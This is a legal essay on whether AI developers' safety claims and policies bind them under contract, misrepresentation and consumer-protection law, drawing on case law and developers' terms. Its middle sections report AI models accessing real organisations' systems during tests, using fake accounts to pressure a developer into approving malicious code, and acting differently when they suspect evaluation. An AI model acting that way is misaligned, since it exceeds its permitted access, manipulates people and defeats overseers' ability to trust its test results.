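Anthropic replaced this version on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving highly capable models: when it has a clear lead, and when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It calls its other safety targets public goals,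 not "hard commitments". For one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records "moderate confidence" of success. Under Lightman's approach, a forecast like that is unlikely to be a promise, although Anthropic met the goal early.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but that did not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

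Critics replied that people had relied on the old wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke important promises. He quotes the company's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" if its safety procedures fell behind. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Both accept that the text always allowed Anthropic to revise it.

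The objection is strong as a matter of trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. But much of the reliance Mowshowitz describes was by people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Contract law does little for them unless they can show that Anthropic made them a promise in return for something.

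### A customer who signed before the change

Suppose a bank read the 2025 policy and signed a contract with Anthropic that December. It would struggle to claim misrepresentation because the pledge was a promise. In *Papanicola*, the guarantor's barrister gave up a misrepresentation claim for this reason and argued for a collateral contract instead, and Picken agreed with him. The bank could still try to show that Anthropic did not mean the pledge in December, but what employees told Habryka suggests that they took it seriously.

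A customer who signed in mid-February 2026 could argue that Anthropic's published intention was already out of date, if Anthropic had by then decided to drop the pledge but had not said so. English cases disagree about whether a person has to disclose a change of mind. In *Traill v Baring* (1864), an insurer said that it would keep part of a risk, then changed its plan before the contract was made and did not tell the other side. The court set the contract aside. In *Wales v Wadham* (1977), a wife honestly told her husband that she would not remarry, then decided to remarry before they made a financial settlement. The court held that she did not have to tell him. A commercial customer would rely on *Traill*, but it would have to find out when Anthropic decided to drop the pledge and show that the pledge had influenced its own decision to sign.

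Arguing that the pledge was a term would not help the bank much either. Anthropic's standard terms do not include the policy, and the policy included a statement that it could change. At most, the bank could argue that Anthropic had promised to follow each version while it was in force. The bank would then need to show that Anthropic passed one of the old triggers before 24 February 2026 and carried on without the required safeguards. Mowshowitz does not identify such an event, and changing a policy by its own procedure does not obviously breach it.

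The date on the document matters even for small revisions. Anthropic's (2026) online version history lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last three months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the related security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A customer who wants to rely on a sentence in the policy should therefore keep a copy from the day it signed the contract. Some statutes require developers to publish changes to their frameworks, which makes the old wording easier to find.

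Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause in AI development but describes voluntary steps that he hopes to "formalize over time". A customer who signs in December 2026 can treat "we have paused" as a statement of existing fact, which has to be true on the day of signing, but the statement does not cover how long the pause will last.

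## The expertise test: who was in a position to know

To decide whether the parties meant a statement as a promise, English courts look at its timing and at which side was better placed to know whether it was true. If the seller knew much more than the buyer, a reasonable observer is more likely to think the seller was vouching for the statement.

### The Morris and the Bentley

In *Oscar Chess v Williams* (1957), Mr Williams traded in a Morris car to a firm of dealers, who allowed him £290 for it. He told them it was a 1948 model, as its registration book stated. The car was a 1939 model worth £175, and somebody had forged the book. The dealers found out about eight months later and sued, but the Court of Appeal ruled against them by two to one. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that a sensible dealer would not expect a private seller with no experience of the trade to guarantee a date he had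 taken from the registration book. The dealers were the experts and could have checked the date before buying.

In *Dick Bentley v Harold Smith* (1965), the buyer asked a dealer, Mr Smith, for a "well vetted" Bentley. Smith sold him one that he said had done only 20,000 miles on a replacement engine, when it had done about 100,000. The Court of Appeal held that Smith's statement about the mileage was a term of the contract. Smith could have learned the car's history by writing to the manufacturer, but had not.

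Denning, who sat in both cases, explained the difference with a presumption. If a seller makes a statement to persuade the buyer, and it does persuade him, the court should infer a promise. The seller can rebut the inference by showing that he was not at fault and that it would be unreasonable to bind him. Williams was able to rebut it, but Smith was not.

This is hard to reconcile with *Heilbut*, in which the House of Lords required evidence of an intention to guarantee before it would find a promise. It also brings fault into an area of law where it normally does not matter. This may be because the Misrepresentation Act was not passed until 1967, which gave the court in 1965 more reason to find a promise. A customer suing a developer would rely on Denning's presumption, and the developer would cite *Heilbut* in response.

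### Esso's forecast

*Esso v Mardon* (1976) concerned a forecast that neither side could check in advance. Esso estimated that a new petrol station in Southport would sell 200,000 gallons a year, and did not revise the estimate after a planning decision cut the station off from direct access to the main street. Mr Mardon thought the figure was too high but deferred to Esso's greater experience. He took the tenancy and lost money.

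The Court of Appeal held that Esso had broken a promise that it had made its sales forecast of 200,000 gallons with reasonable care and skill. Esso had not promised that sales would reach that figure. The court also held Esso liable for negligence, because someone with special knowledge who gives information to persuade another person to sign a contract must take reasonable care that the information is reliable.

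Mardon recovered what he had lost, but not the profits he would have made if the forecast had been right. In the earlier example of an AI system that cost £100,000, a customer who sued on this kind of promise would therefore recover £60,000, not £80,000. Although the promise is a contractual term, the damages for breaking it are about the same as for misrepresentation.

### Photocopiers that could not cause fires

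In the United States, the Seventh Circuit set out a similar test in *Royal Business Machines, Inc. v. Lorraine Corp* (1980). Michael Booher had bought 128 photocopiers from Royal over 18 months, and they worked badly. The court's "decisive test" was whether the seller "asserts a fact of which the buyer is ignorant". The seller is merely giving an opinion if it has no special knowledge and the buyer can be expected to form his own view.

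The trial judge had found eight warranties. The appeal court accepted that four of Royal's statements could be warranties:

- Royal had extensively tested the machines and they were ready to market.
- They were safe and could not cause fires.
- Maintenance would cost no more than half a cent per copy.
- One of the two models would need a service call every 7,000 to 9,000 copies.

The court rejected the others, including a statement that "experience and testing" had shown the need for repairs to be "very low". It held that "very low" was not specific enough to be a statement of fact. This reasoning does not fit the court's own test very well. Royal knew its repair record and a new buyer did not, so the statement looks like a fact of which the buyer was ignorant. The decision suggests that a seller's expertise will not turn a vague statement into a warranty. That is a problem for an American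 customer who wants to sue on claim C, that the risk from misaligned models is low, because "low" is no more specific than "very low".

Under the official commentary to the Uniform Commercial Code, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, a seller's opinion or praise can more easily become part of the bargain. Courts are to ask whether it did so "in the circumstances and in objective judgment", as they would for any other statement by the seller.

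### What only the developer can find out

A developer usually keeps its training records, internal incident reports and unpublished tests private. Unless it releases the model for download, it also keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. When it makes a claim about any of these, it is in Smith's position, and the expertise test points towards treating the claim as a contractual term.

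Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic. If a developer in that position had assured a bank that the filters covered everything, the assurance would have been false in the same way as Smith's statement about the mileage, and only the developer could have checked it.

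Checking can be much harder for a developer than it was for Smith, who needed to write only one letter. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts and that the company found a fourth incident in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

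The fourth incident happened in January 2026, so Anthropic already had the evidence in its records when it rated the misalignment risk as "very low" in February. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A customer who had relied on the February rating would argue that Anthropic could have checked its records earlier. That is a good argument if the rating carried a promise of careful assessment, but it would be weaker support for a claim that Anthropic was dishonest, since the company did not then know about the January incident.

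Even outsiders with good access cannot show the public everything they see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic may have good commercial reasons for this, but a seller that publishes a conclusion and withholds the evidence is asking readers to trust its judgement. That makes it more reasonable for readers to think the seller is vouching that it reached the conclusion with care.

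### What the developer cannot find out

A developer cannot tell from its records how a model will behave in situations it has not tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, wrote in December that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a finding that affects almost any claim about alignment.

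A model can suspect a test and behave as usual, so that figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own measure is narrower. It uses tools that read a model's internal states to find the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good test result.

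Experts can also explain the same behaviour differently. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. The problem may be getting worse, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

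This puts the developer partly in Williams's position. If a model behaves well mainly because it suspects a test, the results are a little like the forged registration book, since the developer can repeat them honestly and still mislead the customer. But Williams had no reason to doubt the book, whereas Anthropic knows its tests have this weakness and has published warnings about it. And unlike the dealers, the typical customer is not an expert who could have checked for itself. The seller most like Williams is probably a small software company that repeats a developer's system card to its own customers.

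### Does *Esso* fit better?

*Esso*, unlike either car case, covers a statement that nobody can verify but that one side can judge much better than the other. Claim C is similar, because the developer is judging an uncertain future from information that its customers lack. After AISI's warning, a well-informed customer could hardly think that the developer was guaranteeing good behaviour, but could reasonably think that it had done the assessment properly.

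On this reading, leaving out something important would be a breach, but a harmful incident would not be one by itself. Esso's mistake was to keep its old estimate after the planning decision changed the site. A developer would make the same mistake if it assessed a model with its safeguards running, then sold it without them and still called the risk low.

It is hard to say what a careful assessment of misalignment involves. Any competent oil company would have seen that the planning decision mattered, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, as Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, thinks developers' safety claims are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove" cleanly. A court would have to judge a developer by what other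 leading developers do, which could be a low standard if they all assess misalignment badly. The court could still recognise plain carelessness, such as ignoring a known incident.

METR's review of claim C is the best evidence of how a court might see it. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

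The review was fairly light. Its three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In a lawsuit, a customer would still quote the review to argue that Anthropic had not done enough work to support its conclusion. Anthropic would quote it to argue that independent experts had reached the same conclusion, so a skilled person could have made the forecast. Anthropic seems to have the better argument about the July models, because the forecast in *Esso* was itself unsound, whereas METR thought "low" was probably right.

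Anthropic's earlier rating is easier to attack. In February it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. By November the two were closer on the level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had judged they had not reached. METR had seen extensive private data by then. When specialists with that much access disagree, a court will probably treat the developer's view as a judgement that a careful expert could hold.

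*Esso* also involved a forecast for one man about one site, and Esso calculated his rent from it. Anthropic published claim C for everyone, so the case helps to decide what a developer promised, but not whether it promised anything to a particular customer.

Customers may not often need *Esso*, because a customer who relies on a promise of care must prove that the developer was careless, whereas the Misrepresentation Act 1967 puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Esso* is more useful when the developer had some grounds for its opinion but allegedly assessed them badly.

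*Dick Bentley* is still the closer case for claims about what a developer did or measured. Claim B, that Mythos 5.2 does less than earlier models to break out of its sandbox in tests, is a report of results that Anthropic can check. There is no good reason to treat it as a promise only that someone took care over those results.

### Four buyers and claim C

The expertise test compares what each party was in a position to know, so the same sentence could be a promise to one buyer and only an opinion to another. Claim C also covers less than many buyers might assume. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic harm, so an agent that deleted a company's invoices would not prove the rating wrong.

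The gap in expertise is widest between Anthropic and a consumer, so it is reasonable for a consumer to trust what Anthropic says about the model. But a court would be unlikely to find a promise in Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic did not write it to sell subscriptions. In the United Kingdom, section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act does not require a comparison of expertise, but it would help only the rare consumer who took the report's rating into account.

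A small deployer is closer to Mardon. Suppose a four-person company builds a booking assistant for dental clinics. It asks the developer's sales team whether the model might tamper with patients' records, and the team sends back the risk report with a note that the risk is low. The company has no testers of its own, and the developer knows why the company is asking. A court could well find that the developer promised it had assessed the risk with care. The developer would reply that the report is about catastrophes, so the company would do better to insist on an answer about patients' records.

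A bank that runs its own tests resembles the dealers in *Oscar Chess*, at least on whatever it can test. After six months it may know more than the developer about how the model behaves on its own network. *Royal Business Machines* shows why this matters when a contract is renewed. Booher's customers had complained of "burn jams" in the photocopiers from February 1975, and he kept buying. The Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial partly because the judge had not considered what Booher knew at each purchase. A statement could be a warranty for his early orders but not for those he placed after learning from experience that it was untrue. If the bank's own logs record the model using passwords it should not have, the bank could hardly renew in reliance on claim C and then sue on it.

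The bank does not learn from its tests about the developer's internal incidents or how the developer trained the model, so its skill in testing should not count against it on those matters. Mardon had business experience and doubted the forecast, but he still won because Esso had better information.

A government institute with early access may know more than the developer about some risks. AISI discovered that Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on, had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic later published its own analysis in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If AISI bought access to the model after that test, it would find it very hard to argue that it had relied on Anthropic's opinion that the risk was low. Another government department that had not seen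 the results would have a better case.

Even a specialist tester depends on the developer for part of what it knows. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release evaluation. Its assessment rested mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. An institute given the same material before a purchase could not rerun every benchmark in ten days. It could form its own opinion on claim C, so a court would be unlikely to treat that claim as a promise. If one of the scores was wrong, the institute would be in much the same position as the man who bought the Bentley, because it would have had to rely on the seller's figure.

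## What the developer's own terms take back

Developers' standard terms contain several clauses meant to limit the developer's liability, even when a customer can show that a safety claim was a representation or a term. Some of these clauses affect whether the customer has a legal claim at all, and others only limit how much it can recover.

### "As is" clauses and warnings about output

Most developers supply their models "as is", meaning the customer takes the service with whatever faults it has. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both use this phrase and disclaim all warranties. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the consumer terms of six chatbots as of November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. All six disclaimed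 warranties, and none gave any assurance about accuracy or performance.

An "as is" clause removes contractual terms that the law would otherwise imply, such as a promise of fitness for a particular purpose. It also helps the developer argue that nobody could reasonably have read a system card as a guarantee. It does little against a claim for misrepresentation, because a false statement about a test is still false if the product comes "as is". OpenAI's clause also doesn't remove its promise to business customers that its services match their documentation, because the clause is expressly subject to that promise.

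Developers disclaim more when they release a model for free download. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models this way in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence states that the model is provided "as is" and excludes all damages unless the law requires them or the developer has agreed to them in writing. A company that redistributes the model may offer its own customers a warranty but must cover any liability this causes the original developer.

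Developers also warn that output may be wrong. Anthropic says in its consumer terms that answers may contain serious errors even when their detail makes them look accurate, and it requires business customers to give their own users a similar warning. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf.

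These warnings mainly affect misrepresentation, because they change what a reasonable customer would understand a safety claim to mean. A customer who has accepted that answers may be false has little basis for complaining that a general claim of reliability meant perfect accuracy. But the warnings are about what the model tells users, and most safety claims concern other matters. For example, a warning that Claude may get facts wrong does not qualify claim B, that Mythos 5.2 does less than earlier models to break out of its sandbox in tests.

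Lawyers write disclaimers to decide who pays if something goes wrong. A developer can believe its own test results and still not want to insure every customer against an error in them. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* therefore reads too much into disclaimers when it contrasts them with the marketing and concludes that developers have "zero confidence in the app".

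### Entire agreement and non-reliance clauses

Under its entire agreement clause, OpenAI's business agreement "supersedes all prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings". Anthropic's commercial terms have a shorter clause to the same effect, and both companies' consumer terms have one too. These clauses stop earlier statements from becoming contractual terms, which is how the pub tenant lost in *Inntrepreneur*.

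A customer could therefore lose a promise it thought it had negotiated. In the earlier example, a bank asked Anthropic to confirm its sandbox results in writing before the bank connected Mythos to its network. If the bank then accepted the standard terms without amending them, Anthropic would argue that those terms had replaced the confirmation. The bank should instead put the confirmation into a signed amendment, which Anthropic's terms allow.

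An entire agreement clause does not by itself bar a claim for misrepresentation. Mr Justice Lightman explained in *Inntrepreneur* that denying a statement contractual force does not affect whether it was a misrepresentation. In *AXA Sun Life v Campbell Martin* (2011), the contract superseded prior "representations" as well as prior agreements under the clause, but the Court of Appeal held that the clause did not exclude liability for misrepresentation. The word "communications" in OpenAI's clause is unlikely to exclude that liability either.

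A developer needs a non-reliance clause to block lawsuits for misrepresentation. In such a clause, the customer declares that it did not rely on any statement outside the contract. Neither company's standard business terms contain one. OpenAI comes closest by stating that it makes "no representation" that its services will meet the customer's requirements or that output will be accurate, but this would not cover a published claim about how OpenAI tested a model.

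Non-reliance clauses are common in negotiated contracts, but English law limits their effect. Under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a clause that excludes or restricts liability for misrepresentation has no effect unless the party relying on it shows that it was reasonable. In *First Tower v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems at a warehouse, but it knew about asbestos there by the time the tenant signed the lease. The lease stated that the tenant had not relied on anything the landlord said.

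The landlord argued that the clause excluded nothing because the parties had agreed that there was no reliance. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that section 3 applied and that the clause was unreasonable. Lord Justice Lewison thought that a clause depriving a tenant of any remedy for false answers to its enquiries could hardly ever be reasonable. A clause that only describes what each side has agreed to do does not have to pass the reasonableness test.

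A bank that sends a developer a security questionnaire is in much the same position as that tenant. It asks because it cannot find out for itself, and the answers would be of little use if the developer could disclaim them. A non-reliance clause that covered only advertising would be easier to defend.

American courts are often more willing to enforce these clauses. Fortnow and Kim cite research finding that some American courts have barred even fraud claims by people who signed a disclaimer, on the ground that they should have read it.

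### Disclaimers that contradict an express warranty

In American sales law, section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives express warranties some protection against disclaimers. A court must read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and if it cannot, the warranty prevails. If the Golfing Gizmo's carton had said both "completely safe" and "sold as is", the sellers could not have used the second phrase to cancel the first.

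The protection is weaker when the warranty is outside the contract. Section 2-316 is subject to the parol evidence rule, under which a court may refuse to consider earlier statements if the parties intended the written contract to be complete. Fortnow and Kim explain that an entire agreement clause and a no-warranty clause can together exclude an express warranty in practice. They cite a 2019 case that a motorhome buyer lost for this reason, and expect customers to have the same difficulty with OpenAI's terms.

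The rule covers earlier written statements as well as oral promises. It makes some sense for oral promises, which are easy to invent later, but less for a system card, whose text can be checked. An American customer who wants to enforce a system card as a warranty should therefore have the contract refer to it.

### Caps, and the right to change the service

A cap does not affect what kind of statement a safety claim is. It limits the sum that the customer can recover.

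| Terms | Date | Cap on the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers | 8 October 2025 | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025 | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, businesses | 17 June 2025 | 12 months' fees |

ConductAtlas gives the date for Anthropic's business terms. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's business terms effective 1 January 2026, the cap is still 12 months' payments.

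A consumer who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic's consumer terms also exclude all damages, including direct ones, so the $120 cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. Both companies' business terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

OpenAI's liability cap for business customers does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, although it applies only as far as the law permits. A customer with evidence that a developer was grossly negligent about a published test result would therefore be better off under OpenAI's wording.

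Developers also keep the right to change the service, which mainly weakens any promise that a model will keep performing as it did in a test. Pandit and colleagues found this right in all six sets of consumer terms. It does not protect a developer from a misrepresentation claim, which depends on what was true when the customer signed.

If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI will notify business customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. This might let customers leave if an update made the model refuse more requests, but not if it weakened the model's safeguards, since that might not reduce functionality.

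### A loss of £500,000

Suppose a payroll company pays £40,000 a year for a model after the developer tells it that, in a test, the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to extract confidential data. The true figure was 90%. Attackers then use the model to steal client records, and the company spends £500,000 on investigating the theft and compensating its clients. The loss is of a kind the company can recover, but the contract, which is governed by English law, caps the developer's liability for all claims connected with it at 12 months' fees.

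If the 99% figure was a term, the company recovers £40,000 and bears the other £460,000, unless the cap is unenforceable. Because the company signed the developer's standard terms, the developer has to show that the cap was reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The court judges whether the cap was reasonable when the parties signed, based on factors including each side's bargaining strength and whether the developer could have insured against the loss.

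Two software cases suggest how a court might treat a liability cap. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software made a council overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but had insurance of £50 million, and the court refused to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price against a claim for about £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. A small company that clicked to accept a developer's terms has the better argument under *St Albans*, although a court may hesitate to make a developer charging £40,000 a year liable for losses many times that amount.

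If the figure was a careless misrepresentation, the cap has to pass the same reasonableness test, this time under section 3 of the 1967 Act. The company recovers £40,000 if the cap passes and £500,000 if it fails. The cap is more likely to pass than the clause in *First Tower*, which would have left the tenant with nothing. But the company could not have checked the 99% figure, which makes it harder for the developer to justify limiting its liability for the error.

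The wording of the cap could matter before the court considers whether it is reasonable. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to these Terms", in contract or otherwise. OpenAI's cap covers liability "under the Agreement", so a customer could argue that it does not cover misrepresentation, because that liability comes from statute rather than the agreement.

If the developer knew that the true figure was 90%, the company recovers the full £500,000. The House of Lords held in *S Pearson & Son v Dublin Corporation* (1907) that a party cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. The contractor had agreed to do its own checks on the city's information about the site, but that clause did not protect the city if the information was fraudulent. A California statute sets a similar rule, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that it covers caps on damages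 for wilful injury as well as complete exclusions.

A real British customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would start from Irish law, because both companies' business terms specify it. Ireland also has a statute requiring clauses that exclude liability for misrepresentation to be fair and reasonable, so the result might well be similar. But both companies send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration, so courts will have few chances to rule on these clauses.

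### Rights that consumers keep

In the United Kingdom, businesses have much less freedom to limit their liability to consumers. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service cannot exclude liability for a statement that section 50 treats as a term of the contract, or cap that liability below the price paid. Any higher cap must be fair. No business can limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so a cap of $100 or a year's payments would not protect OpenAI if its negligence led to a British teenager's injury.

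In the European Union, a 2019 directive gives consumers of digital services rights that a contract cannot remove. A service must have the qualities, including security, that a consumer can reasonably expect in light of the supplier's public statements, particularly its advertising. To avoid this requirement, the supplier must tell the consumer specifically how the service falls short, and the consumer must separately accept the shortfall. A general "as is" clause is not enough.

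OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are very different from its American ones. They include a promise to provide the service "with reasonable skill and care", and the liability cap of $100 or 12 months' payments applies only to business use. ChatGPT is much the same product in both places, so the difference presumably reflects what the law requires more than how reliable OpenAI thinks the model is.

Not every developer has adapted its terms. Pandit and colleagues found that DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived, and they argue that this is unfair under EU rules. They say the right to change a service without notice may also be unfair. However, the EU's list of suspect clauses is only indicative, and a developer could try to justify such a change with a valid reason, such as fixing a security flaw.

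### Guarantees for copyright but not for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) surveyed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their models "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. Several also required the customer to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses if someone else sues it. Anthropic's indemnity was the broadest, because it covered essentially any claim related to a business's use of the model, even if the business had followed the rules.

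Since then, developers have begun to give indemnities as well as take them. Durner, in *Anthropic Indemnification*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that from 1 January 2024 it would defend business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its models. Anthropic now covers claims about its training data as well as output, and its liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. OpenAI offers business customers a similar uncapped indemnity for output.

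Anthropic has narrowed the indemnity it asks of business customers, while OpenAI has widened its own. Anthropic now asks businesses to cover only claims about their own inputs and data, or about use that breaks its rules, though its consumer terms still have a very broad indemnity. Under an older version of OpenAI's business terms, customers covered claims about their input, their applications and their breaches of the agreement. By May 2025, OpenAI had replaced "Input" with "Customer Content", which includes the model's output. A business could therefore have to pay when a third party sues OpenAI over something the model wrote, although who ultimately bears the loss also depends on the other contracts in the supply chain.

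Neither company's standard business terms contain a comparable indemnity for safety. If a model copies a novel, the developer will defend the customer without limit, but if it leaks the customer's records, the customer has to show that the developer broke a promise or made a false statement, and then overcome the liability cap. Developers have commercial reasons for the difference. They chose the training data and can estimate the copyright risk, but the damage from a leak depends on what the customer has connected to the model, and one flaw could affect thousands of customers at once.

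Even so, developers will accept an uncapped risk when they can attach conditions to it, as they do in their copyright indemnities. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A developer could offer to cover data leaks on the same condition, perhaps up to a fixed sum, and a large customer relying on a system card would have good reason to ask for that cover.

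## Laws that punish misleading safety claims without a contract

A developer's terms bind only the customers who accept them, so an "as is" clause or a liability cap does not stop a state attorney general from suing over a misleading safety claim. Public authorities sue under consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit misleading trade practices whether or not anyone has a contract with the company. Ten American states sued OpenAI under such statutes between June and November 2026.

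### What an authority has to prove

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is a typical example. According to the Florida Attorney General's complaint, a statement is deceptive under the Act if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state does not have to find someone who subscribed because they believed the claim.

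Florida's complaint shows the difference because it challenges much the same advertising under both the statute and common law. The third count alleges deception under the statute and does not mention reliance. The ninth count alleges fraudulent misrepresentation under common law, so the state also has to allege that Floridians relied on OpenAI's statements when they decided to use ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Such carelessness is not enough for fraud, but it is enough for a civil penalty under the statute, which treats a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

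The statute also covers omissions, so Florida can argue that advertisements for ChatGPT mislead people by not mentioning that it makes mistakes. Under English law, a seller who says nothing has usually made no misrepresentation. The Florida statute prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Most of the practices Florida calls unfair, such as offering ChatGPT to children without checking their age, involve no safety claim, so a developer could not avoid that part of the case by publishing fewer safety claims.

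Individual consumers can often sue under these statutes too, but they have to prove more. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must prove that they lost money or property because of the practice and, if the case is about a false statement, that they relied on it. California's attorney general does not have to prove either.

### How far puffery survives

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The FTC generally does not pursue "obviously exaggerated or puffing" claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Under Florida's Act, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so OpenAI can argue that its claims were puffery, much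 as it could in a contract case.

But the defence is narrower in practice. The FTC presumes that health and safety claims are material. It judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group from the point of view of a reasonable member of that group, so a court following the policy would read an advertisement for parents as a reasonable parent would. The FTC also warns that accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. OpenAI warns in its terms that answers may be wrong, but few parents will have those terms in front of them when they see an advertisement.

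Under a separate FTC policy, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. In 2025 the agency applied this policy to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general writing found it 53% accurate. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The policy resembles the English rule on careless misstatements, which requires the speaker to prove they had reasonable grounds for the statement, but it applies even if no customer has signed a contract.

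Article 5(3) of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects puffery, which it calls "the common and legitimate advertising practice of making exaggerated statements", and statements that are not meant to be taken literally. Under the same paragraph, authorities must consider the average member of a vulnerable group, such as children, if the trader could foresee that a practice would affect only that group. A court would probably allow less exaggeration in an advertisement aimed at 14-year-olds than in one aimed at software engineers.

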